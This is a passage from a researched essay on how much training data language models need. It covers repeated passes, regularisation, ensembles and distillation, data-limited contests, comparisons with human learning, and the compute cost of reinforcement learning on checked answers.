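Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. The fortieth pass takes as much compute as the first but helps only as much as 8 billion fresh tokens would. In the largest direct comparison, a model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. If the demand for text doubles every year, four passes would postpone a shortage by nearly two years, and unlimited passes would postpone it by at most four years.

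When text is scarce, extra parameters also lose value, and they do so faster than extra passes over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore advise increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the size of the model. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Their recommended model had 27 percent fewer parameters than one sized by the Chinchilla rule and reached a lower loss.

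The formula wrongly assumes that extra passes never do harm. In some runs, including some with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training, and the formula predicted a much lower final loss than the models reached. The 40-pass row is therefore probably too optimistic for ordinary training. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole dataset evenly, while real collections contain some passages many more times than others. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that uneven repetition can make training less efficient. In those experiments, repeated text made up a tenth of the training tokens, and the largest model had 344 million parameters.

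### Overfitting and weight decay

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, starting with the standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. A model with 300 million parameters improved at first, then got worse with further passes. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of passes.

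The cause is overfitting. A large model that sees the same passages many times can lower its training loss by memorising them, including details that do not recur in other text. Its predictions on new text then get worse even as its training loss keeps falling.

Methods that discourage overfitting are called regularisation. One of the most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if many examples support it. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. When Kim and colleagues tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes, the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for their two largest.

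With this change, larger models did better again. The loss followed the curve

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model's size roughly halves the distance to 3.43, which is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained this way on the 200 million tokens. The curve rests on only four sizes of model, but the largest had 140 times as many parameters for its data as Chinchilla's balance would allow. When Kim's team repeated the estimate with different random seeds, the limit moved by at most 0.02.

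### Ensembles and distillation

Kim and colleagues built an ensemble, a group of models that make predictions together, by training several models on the same text and averaging the scores they gave to each possible next token. Each model had different random starting parameters and saw the passages in a different order. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that may explain this. In this theory, text contains many features that help with prediction, a single model tends to rely on some of them and neglect the rest, and separately trained models rely on different ones.

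Models that perform worse on their own can make a better ensemble. Training each member for more passes with less weight decay made it overfit more but improved the ensemble. As the number of 300-million-parameter members grows without limit, the ensemble's loss approaches an estimated 3.27. Increasing the size of each member as well lowers the estimated limit to 3.17.

To express these gains as data efficiency, Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

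| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that loss | Best result from models they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× |

The 5.17 figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. The 3.75 result came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, so it is the safer measure of what the method has achieved.

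An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute through distillation. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of the generated text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model was an eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over the best single 300-million-parameter model. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the single model.

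The teachers learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so this procedure, unlike distillation from a commercial model, brings in no outside data. The gain in data efficiency is therefore real, although training the teachers and generating the text take extra compute. Distillation also worked with a single teacher no larger than the student, so here too extra compute made existing data more useful to a limited learner.

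The improvements in loss carried over to benchmark tests. On three simple benchmarks, the best ensemble beat the best model trained without the stronger regularisation by an average of 9 percent. The researchers chose their methods before looking at these benchmarks.

Their largest figure, 17.5 times, comes from continuing to train Llama 3.2 3B, a model Meta had already pre-trained, on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical dataset of 73 billion.

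| Training | Average score on three mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches as well | 34.5% |
| Repeated passes as well | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| All 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2% |

About half of the improvement over the usual settings came from smaller batches and repeated passes, and half from the ensemble. The figure of 17.5 overstates the advantage over a well-tuned baseline, because the run with all the data used the usual settings. It also measures how efficiently an already trained model learned more mathematics, not how much text a model would need to learn mathematics from scratch.

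### The NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026, the research company Q Labs turned this kind of experiment into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Contestants train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, and the lowest loss on other text from the same source wins. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, text is plentiful and the fastest run wins. One division of the Slowrun allows almost unlimited compute, and these are some of its records.

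| Date (2026) | Main change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 |
| 27 February | Ensemble of eight models | 3.264 |
| 5 March | New network design and longer training | 3.166 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before it | 3.126 |
| 31 March | Ensemble of 20 models | 3.024 |
| 23 April | More models and several new training methods | 3.001 |

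The first entry took 47 minutes on eight H100 chips and cost about $12. The last took 68 hours on 32 chips, or about 350 times as many chip-hours. The extra compute explains only part of the improvement. In another division, which limits contestants to one hour on eight chips, the loss fell from 3.402 to 3.195 by 26 April, about half the reduction in the unlimited division. Contestants achieved this with only about a quarter more compute than the first entry, by making many small changes to the network, the optimiser and the order of the text. This is some of the clearest evidence that better algorithms can extract more from the same text, though even the one-hour runs use about 100 times the compute of an ordinary single pass.

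In March 2026 Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the gain to 12.9 times. Its method obtains many models from each training run instead of starting a new run for every member of the ensemble. The learning rate rises and falls every two passes through the data, and the researchers save a copy of the model each time the rate reaches its lowest point. Raising the rate again changes the model enough that the next copy makes somewhat different mistakes. After a warm-up period, each copy also learns to imitate the previous copy's probabilities. The researchers use a small set of other text to decide how much weight each copy should have in the ensemble.

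| Method | Total passes | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | about 10× |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12× |
| q0 | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9× |

The method needed only about 56 passes to match the eight separate models. But increasing the total from 256 passes to 960 reduced the loss by only 0.016, so the returns to compute were already falling steeply. Mandal and colleagues also report a 16-fold gain in data efficiency, measured by accuracy on three benchmarks instead of by loss. That figure is less reliable, because each benchmark improved by only one or two percentage points, with standard errors of about one point.

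q0 is presented as a practical relative of Solomonoff induction. The resemblance is loose, because q0 combines at most a few hundred similar networks and weights them by how well they predict new text, not by their simplicity.

The slowrun's multipliers cannot be compared directly with the estimate of 5.17 because they are measured against a weaker baseline, which makes the same loss look like a larger gain. Q Labs measures data efficiency against nanochat's standard training, whereas Kim and colleagues compared their ensembles with a recipe that already repeated the text for a well-chosen number of passes.

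### Smaller batches

A training run processes passages in batches and adjusts the parameters once after each batch. Large batches let more chips work at the same time, so developers usually make them as large as they can without wasting too much compute. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that such large batches are a disadvantage when a model trains on the same text many times.

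The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 1 billion unique tokens. The researcher tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each row.

| Method | Passages per batch | Lowest loss | Passes at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled passages | 512 | 3.124 | 8 |
| Shuffled passages | 64 | 2.977 | 20 |
| Documents recombined into new passages for every pass | 64 | 2.971 | 24 |
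| The same, with shared and decayed token tables | 64 | 2.946 | 32 |

The last row refers to the tables of numbers that represent each token at the network's input and output. Using one table for both and applying weight decay to it delayed overfitting. For a model with 153 million parameters, all these changes together raised the optimal number of passes over the data from 40 to 240.

Small batches probably help because they give noisier estimates of how the parameters should change, which makes it harder to memorise particular passages. Batches can also be too small. With 16 passages per batch, the model fitted the training text better than with 64 but did worse on new text.

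These results show that the estimated floors of 3.43 and 3.17 are limits of particular recipes, and that a better recipe could get below them with the same text. Kim and colleagues chose one batch size from single-pass tests and used the same passages in the same order on every pass. Min found that reshuffling the passages by itself lowered the loss from 3.011 to 2.977. With batches of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 worked best throughout, so stronger decay may partly compensate for batches that are too large.

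### Artificial languages

Another approach, called pre-pretraining, trains a model on artificial data before any human text. One kind of data consists of nested brackets of many types, in which every opening bracket needs a matching close. Another comes from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a small random network updates repeatedly. Neither contains facts about the world, but both require a model to track relationships between distant symbols, which might also help with language. Developers could generate unlimited amounts of either.

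Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a 1-billion-parameter model on brackets first lowered its perplexity by about 2 percent. In 2026 Lee and colleagues reported a 5.7 percent reduction for a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained first on cellular automata. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) then tested this kind of initial training on several languages, including Czech and Albanian, with two model sizes and two tokenisers, and found that it does not always help.

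Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, traced part of the earlier gain to the comparison model. Using the original settings, they reproduced a 5.4 percent reduction in perplexity from training first on cellular automata. When they drew the initial values of the token embeddings from a much narrower range, both models improved, but the model that had not trained on cellular automata improved more and the gap closed.

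They also found that, with 100 million tokens of human text and a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, spending the whole budget on repeated passes over the text gave a lower loss than spending any of it on artificial data. Training on artificial data didn't help when text was plentiful either, including for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. It helped only when it was added on top of the normal budget and the model had 50 or 100 million tokens of text. With 1 billion tokens, the benefit disappeared.

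The models forgot much of what they had learned from the artificial data once training switched to human text. Mixing in artificial data throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not clearly improve their language predictions. This may not hold for larger models. Stern and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who found better benchmark scores at larger scale but did not claim a lower loss.

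### Diffusion models and rewritten text

Ordinary language models always predict the next token from the ones before it, so each pass over a passage trains them on the same predictions. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, using the text on both sides. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the model can train on many different predictions from the same passage. This should delay overfitting, but learning to predict from every combination of visible tokens takes more compute. In 2025 Prabhudesai and colleagues reported that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when data is limited.

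It is less clear that diffusion models beat ordinary models trained as well as possible. According to Kim and colleagues, most recent papers on data-efficient training, including those on diffusion models, did not choose the best number of passes over the data, and none tuned the regularisation. An ordinary model with weak regularisation overfits early, which makes any alternative look better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary training and training on hidden tokens more fairly, using the same framework to model the best loss each can reach for a given number of parameters and unique tokens.

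Developers can also use a language model to rewrite a corpus. A paraphrase keeps roughly the same content but changes the wording, so the model being trained cannot do well just by memorising the original sentences. Kim's team notes that developers of some of the strongest open models have adopted this method. Paraphrasing is a more elaborate version of recombining documents into new passages, which changes each sentence's context but not its words.

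Rewriting a dataset with a model raises the same accounting problems as other model-written text, and the model may also add facts that the supposedly fixed dataset lacks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated passes with paraphrases, using up to 30 billion fresh tokens and 120 billion additional ones. It doesn't count the compute used to write the paraphrases as training compute, on the grounds that developers can do that work separately. That is reasonable for planning a training run but understates the compute needed to produce the extra data.

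Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tasks that involved only natural language. This makes up for a shortage of English text by adding human data of another kind, so it is not evidence of a better learning algorithm.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

The finding about four passes has the best support at large scale, because its experiments included datasets with tens of billions of unique tokens. The larger gains were measured on much smaller datasets. The slowrun uses 100 million tokens, the tests of ensembles use up to 1.6 billion, and the tests of batch size use up to 3 billion. Q Labs calls it an open question how its methods behave at larger scale.

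Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains would last. They estimated the lowest loss of each recipe with 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, then fitted a curve of the form A/D^α + E to each set of four results. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors were between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes have the same exponent and the same floor, their curves differ only in A, and the ratio of their data efficiency is the same at every scale:

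(A_old/A_new)^(1/α)

However, the fitted floors are too uncertain to confirm this at the scale of commercial models. With a shared floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.235, the standard recipe's loss at 10 trillion tokens would be only about 0.05 higher than the best ensemble's. The fitted floors differ by as much as 0.07, so a small error in either could erase the predicted advantage or more than double it. The extrapolation also covers a 6,000-fold increase in data, and the researchers expect the curves to be noisy.

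Time may be a greater obstacle than compute. Min extrapolated the small-batch results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. The best training run would make about 214 passes over the data in 340 million steps. It would use about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the compute of today's largest runs, but because the steps must run one after another, it would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100 chips. Splitting the model across eight times as many chips would make training only about 3.75 times faster, so it would still take about six years. Min stresses that these figures, which lie far beyond the range of the experiments, are only illustrative.

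A developer with a deadline can use larger batches and accept a somewhat higher loss. But more chips do not always help. In one test with a long enough deadline, a small batch on 16 chips reached a lower loss than a larger batch on 64. Ensembles also suit a developer with many chips but little time, because the models can train simultaneously. This advantage is smaller for methods in which each model learns from the previous one.

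All these methods use far more compute to learn more from the same data. Training five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, for about 16 passes over 200 million tokens, takes roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 11,000 times the compute of a single balanced pass over the same text. With unlimited fresh text, the same compute could train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 21 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as much text. Muennighoff and colleagues found a similar tradeoff without ensembles. With 100 million unique tokens, they could cut the loss by more than half compared with one balanced pass, but only by using about 7,000 times the compute.

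Studies that measure software progress by the compute needed to reach a given loss would therefore count such methods as a step backwards, unless the developer had already run out of new training text.

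## Comparisons with human learning

The slowrun's best methods got as much from 100 million tokens as a standard recipe gets from about 1.3 billion. Children learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text that developers use to train a frontier model, which suggests that much better learning algorithms than today's are possible and would bring far larger gains.

In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues from the human brain that a more efficient learning algorithm is possible, and expects automated AI research to find one quickly. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, replies that inventing new paradigms is probably what automated researchers will be worst at. Human brains show that efficient learning is possible, but not that it is easy to discover or to run on computer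 chips. They indicate how large the gain could be only if the comparison between people and models is fair.

### The data ratio

Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words by age 18

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens, though at three quarters of a word per token it is closer to 280 million. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times his human figure and 200 trillion is a million times, so his "close to a million fold" is the upper end of the range. The 41 trillion or so tokens that today's largest runs would need under Chinchilla's balance are roughly 150,000 times the 280 million estimate.

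The human figure in the ratio is also uncertain. Patel's rate comes to 32,000 words a day, close to the 30,000 that *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) takes from a 1995 study by Hart and Risley. But *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, or 22 million to 216 million over 18 years. Patel's estimate is near the top of that range, and using a figure near the bottom would make the ratio about ten times larger.

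Published descriptions of the gap vary even more. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts it at five to six orders of magnitude, while *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives three to four. The lower range doesn't fit the second paper's own figures of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 100 million words for a 13-year-old, which imply a ratio of about 110,000.

However, the ratio compares how much text people and models receive, not how much they need to reach the same level of skill. A frontier model learns dozens of languages and far more subjects than any person does, and much of its training text is irrelevant to any one language or subject. A fairer test is to train a model on only as much text as one person receives and see what it learns.

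### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual contest to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. Its main English track allows at most 100 million words, about what a 13-year-old has heard, and a smaller track allows 10 million. Contestants may train on the text for at most ten passes. The standard 2025 dataset included 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles.

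*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results for 2025. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All of them fell short of people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat the baselines, which included the previous year's winning design. The best entries changed the network or the training objective, and using more compute did not clearly help in either text-only track.

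The available scores for 2026 come from contestants. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn during training how to split words into pieces. The table compares the better of its two designs with the organisers' GPT-2 baseline, both trained on 100 million words.

| Test | Random guessing | GPT-2 baseline | SubSegDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50.0% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
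| Dialogue and questions (BLiMP supplement) | 50.0% | 65.0% | 68.7% |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50.0% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Tracking objects that move (Entity Tracking) | 20.0% | 16.9% | 22.3% |
| Properties of new concepts (COMPS) | 50.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Physical common sense (GlobalPIQA) | 37.5% | 36.6% | 40.0% |

The models learned much of grammar but did little better than guessing on the tests of objects and physical common sense. The 10-million-word track shows the same pattern. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared ten leading entries on 8 September 2026, including two of their own. The entries scored 67 to 73 percent on grammar and 36 to 41 percent on physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5 percent.

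For grammar, the data ratio greatly exaggerates how much text a model needs. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that a 410-million-parameter Pythia model scored 80.5 percent on BLiMP after about 300 billion tokens. SubSegDeBERTa scored within a few points of that on less than a two-thousandth as much distinct text, though it was trained on that text ten times and the two evaluations may differ in detail. People still do better. BLiMP's creators reported in 2020 that the majority judgement of human raters matched the intended answer 96.4 percent of the time.

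Models trained on this much text remain far from human level in other abilities. Charpentier and colleagues highlight a study of pragmatics (working out what a speaker implies) in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children. Children also learn new words faster as they gain experience, while *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* finds no such speed-up in language models, even those trained on speech addressed to children. If so, children's advantage over models grows as they learn and does not come only from a better start.

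### Senses and feedback

BabyLM's text-only models lack most of what a child experiences. Patel estimates that counting everything people see, hear and touch would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If that total were 20 billion to 200 billion, the ratio of 41 trillion tokens to it would fall to between 200 and 2,000.

Counting what children see can reverse the comparison, so that they take in more data than language models do, but there is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old's eyes had taken in about 50 times as many bytes as there were in the training text of the largest language models. Much of that visual data is repetitive, since a view changes little from one moment to the next, so the raw byte count probably overstates how much a child could learn from it.

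Patel replies that blind people and deaf people are as generally intelligent as anyone else, so the extra sensory data can't be what makes people smart. This shows that no single sense is essential, but not that people could do without this experience altogether, since a blind person still hears, touches and acts, and a deaf person still sees. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, which is doubtful for fluent signers, who receive language through conversation too.

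Physical experience also complicates one of Patel's best examples. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, Waymo and Tesla needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so the companies would have needed at least 93 million to 930 million hours of comparable data. If only the 20 hours of practice counted, the same ratio would imply at least 20,000 to 200,000 hours. Patel does not give the companies' totals, and the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the earlier years count.

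Feedback from other people is another possible explanation. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) argues that children's interactions give them learning signals that plain text prediction lacks. BabyLM tested this in 2025 by letting small models learn from a larger teacher. In the winning entry, a Llama model graded the student's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. The student averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, and the best model that learned from pictures as well as text averaged 55.8, compared with 63.0 for the best text-only baseline.

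These experiments are too limited to show that senses and feedback don't matter. The picture track had only one entry, its models had half as much ordinary text, and the supplied image data may have held them back. The experiments do show that adding pictures or a teacher to current methods has not closed the gap.

### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a more equal comparison because a person and a program can practise for the same length of time. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The human reference scores come from a professional player who, according to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), practised under the same limit. Researchers convert each result to

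(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A result of 1 means the program matched the human player. The mean across games can be misleading because a few easy games produce very high results. For example, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference values for Boxing of 12.1 for the human and 0.1 for random play, so a program that scored 96 would get a result of 8. The median is a better guide to the typical game.

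*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human player on both measures. EfficientZero learns to predict the consequences of its actions and searches through possible moves before choosing one. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) improved on it. BBF, a 2023 system, instead trains a larger network repeatedly on each experience and resets part of it at intervals to keep it from getting stuck. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) adds methods for keeping such training stable.

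| System | Experience per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million frames | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 400,000 frames | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| BBF (2023) | 400,000 frames | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 400,000 frames | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| Controlled bootstrapping (2026) | 400,000 frames | 1.80 | 1.05 |

EfficientZero achieved a higher median score than DQN with one five-hundredth of the experience. This is one of the clearest cases of better algorithms replacing data, because both programs played the same games and started with no knowledge of them. The improvement is equivalent to halving the experience needed about every nine months, which is within the range Dorner found in 2021.

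A larger network alone does not explain such gains. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) made BBF's network about five times larger, and its score fell from 0.84 to 0.72. Five BBF networks that averaged their estimates scored 0.96, with about as many parameters in total as the enlarged network. These scores are averages of the middle half of all results, and all three systems reused each experience less than the published BBF does. The ensemble beat the single network in only 15 of the 26 games and used about eight times the compute.

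Atari games cover a much narrower range of skills than people learn. The benchmark leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory, and researchers have spent years refining their methods on the same 26 games. Even the 2026 system in the table beat the human player in only 14 of them. However, the human player began with a lifetime of knowledge about objects, enemies and goals, which makes the programs' results more impressive.

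### Evolution as prior training

Some of that knowledge may be inherited. If evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, a fair comparison would count the experience of a person's ancestors as well as the person's own. Patel objects that the human genome is too small to store a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, although its three billion letters, with four possible values each, take only 0.75 gigabytes. He estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, which would take 5 terabytes at one byte each.

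The human genome is too small to list the strength of every connection in the brain, but it can still contain assumptions that can replace a lot of data if they suit the world. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and loss functions (the goals that learning tries to meet), and that people learn the rest during their lives.

If he is right, people mainly inherit a better learning algorithm, as the claim about human efficiency requires. But evolution took the lives and deaths of countless animals to find it. Leaving them out is like leaving out the teacher's training when measuring the resources used in distillation. So the ratio may be a fair estimate of how much less data a better algorithm would need, but it doesn't measure the resources needed to find that algorithm.

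Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each new skill after pre-training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for a single skill. A model may also attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

### Brain size and organisation

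Perhaps people learn efficiently because their brains are so large. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with the 5 trillion parameters he attributes to frontier models. Larger models do need less data to reach a given loss, but the scaling law limits the saving. A model with infinitely many parameters would have no parameter penalty, so it could accept a larger data penalty and still match the loss of a compute-optimal model. The amount of data it needed would fall by a factor of

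(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 7 with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, and about 10 by Patel's own figure. Both are far below 100,000, so if the formula holds, enlarging current models cannot make them as efficient as the ratio suggests people are. However, a synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter, and the formula describes one kind of network trained on text.

Comparisons with other primates seem to favour scale. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of its size. On this reading, evolution produced language and science by enlarging a standard primate brain.

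But the same research shows that organisation matters too. Primates fit many more neurons into a given volume than rodents do, and Herculano-Houzel calculates that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. An African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's.

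Raising different species in the same surroundings comes closer to a controlled test. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much like a child. After years of training, she could say about four words. This was partly because of her vocal tract, but later apes that learned signs or symbols also fell far short of children's language. The difference must lie mainly in the learner. The comparison doesn't show whether brain size or organisation matters more, because human and chimpanzee brains differ in both.

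### Shared training and learning within a session

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, another essay by Patel, argues that developers may not need to match human efficiency during training, because they pay for training only once. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would be a hopeless employee, but a model that needs to do so can still be a good investment, because developers can spread the cost across billions of sessions.

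This is a strong reply to the claim that inefficient training makes AI uneconomic, but it doesn't show that models learn efficiently. Better evidence of efficient learning is that models can learn quickly within a session. A model can read the manual for an unfamiliar programming language and begin using the language at once, without any change to its parameters. On this view, pre-training is comparable to evolution, and learning within a session to a person's own learning.

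Models can learn from examples in a prompt only after training on a great deal of text. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM's models saw too little to do this robustly. They cite research in which the internal mechanism for it appeared only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, about 9 to 18 times what a person takes in by age 18.

A model loses what it learns in a session unless developers save it as notes or train the model on it. Patel notes that many employees take six months to become productive, and that a long enough context might hold those six months of experience. But models tend to perform worse with long contexts. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a model can repeat thousands of times in a simulator. Winning an election or building a company offers few attempts and takes months or years to produce a result. Patel argues that training on simulated tasks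 may not prepare a model for such work, but he treats this as an open question.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gives the thesis about intelligence its most precise form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, the measure for each task is

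difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty term is larger when a task differs more from what the system has already encountered, so a system gets little credit for tasks that closely resemble its training data, however well it does them. Chollet discounts this kind of performance because developers with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can give a system almost any level of skill. He recommends comparing people and machines on tasks that require only basic knowledge both can have, such as an understanding of objects, numbers and simple geometry.

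Someone who accepts this definition should give little weight to most recorded gains in benchmark scores. Treating pre-training as a substitute for evolution doesn't change this, because prior knowledge and experience both count against the system. The measure does not include compute, so the slowrun's ensembles count as progress despite the enormous amount of compute they use. EfficientZero also counts as more intelligent than DQN within the narrow range of Atari games.

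Under this definition, using data well necessarily matters more than having a lot of it. But past gains in capability are gains in skill, so the definition doesn't show that better algorithms caused most of them. It also leaves open whether efficient learners will be the most useful systems, since one that learned slowly from trillions of tokens may still do a job better than one that learned quickly from far fewer.

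For someone who judges an AI system by what it can do, rather than by how efficiently it learns, needing more data than a human does is only a practical constraint on building it. This constraint matters little for common tasks with plenty of examples, such as routine programming, but much more for rare diseases, new businesses and other work where data is scarce. Developers would therefore still need a more efficient learner for some tasks.

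## Post-training gains and measurements inside AI companies

Most controlled experiments on algorithms and data cover only pre-training, but since late 2024 much of the improvement in AI systems has come from post-training. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that in the first ten months of 2025, the best score rose from about 10 to 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, and from about 5 to 25 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers more than 100 fields. It attributes the rise to reasoning models and notes that the gains came largely without larger training runs.

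### Learning from checked answers

To make a reasoning model, developers take a language model that has finished pre-training and apply reinforcement learning. They give it problems with answers that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that has to pass certain tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its working before it answers. The program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one common method, each attempt i then gets a score called its advantage:

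A_i = r_i − average reward for the same problem

Training adjusts the parameters to increase the sum, over all attempts, of

A_i × ln p(attempt i)

where p is the probability the model gives to the whole text of the attempt, including the working.

If the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the text of the two right attempts more likely and the text of the other six less likely. Over many problems, the model more often does things that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step or starting again after a mistake, without anyone having to write out the working for it.

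Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because it is an algorithm, a source of data and a use of compute all at once. Researchers had to invent the rule for turning rewards into adjustments to the model. The model's correct attempts are new training text, which is why Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data. Generating all the attempts, including the failures, takes a lot of compute.

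The supply of problems limits the method too. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Developers therefore need problems that the current model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Removing any one of the algorithm, the problems or the compute would eliminate nearly the whole gain, so ablations cannot divide the credit among them.

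Reinforcement learning also gets little information from each attempt. With a success rate of one in four, learning whether an attempt was right provides about 0.8 bits. Ordinary text of 10,000 tokens, at a loss of 2, would provide about 29,000 bits, some 36,000 times as much as an attempt of the same length. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has estimated that reinforcement learning is on the order of a million times less compute-efficient than pre-training. The calculation above gives about the same ratio for attempts of 300,000 tokens. However, much of the information in ordinary text is noise or trivia, while the reward directly concerns whether the model can do the task. The ratio is therefore better evidence that reasoning models learn inefficiently than that their training is not worth the compute.

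### Post-training gains in units of compute

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review, which introduced the compute-equivalent gain, covered five kinds of improvement made after pre-training: teaching a model to use tools, better prompts, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task, choosing the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. Typical gains were equivalent to using 5 to 30 times the training compute, while the extra training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run.

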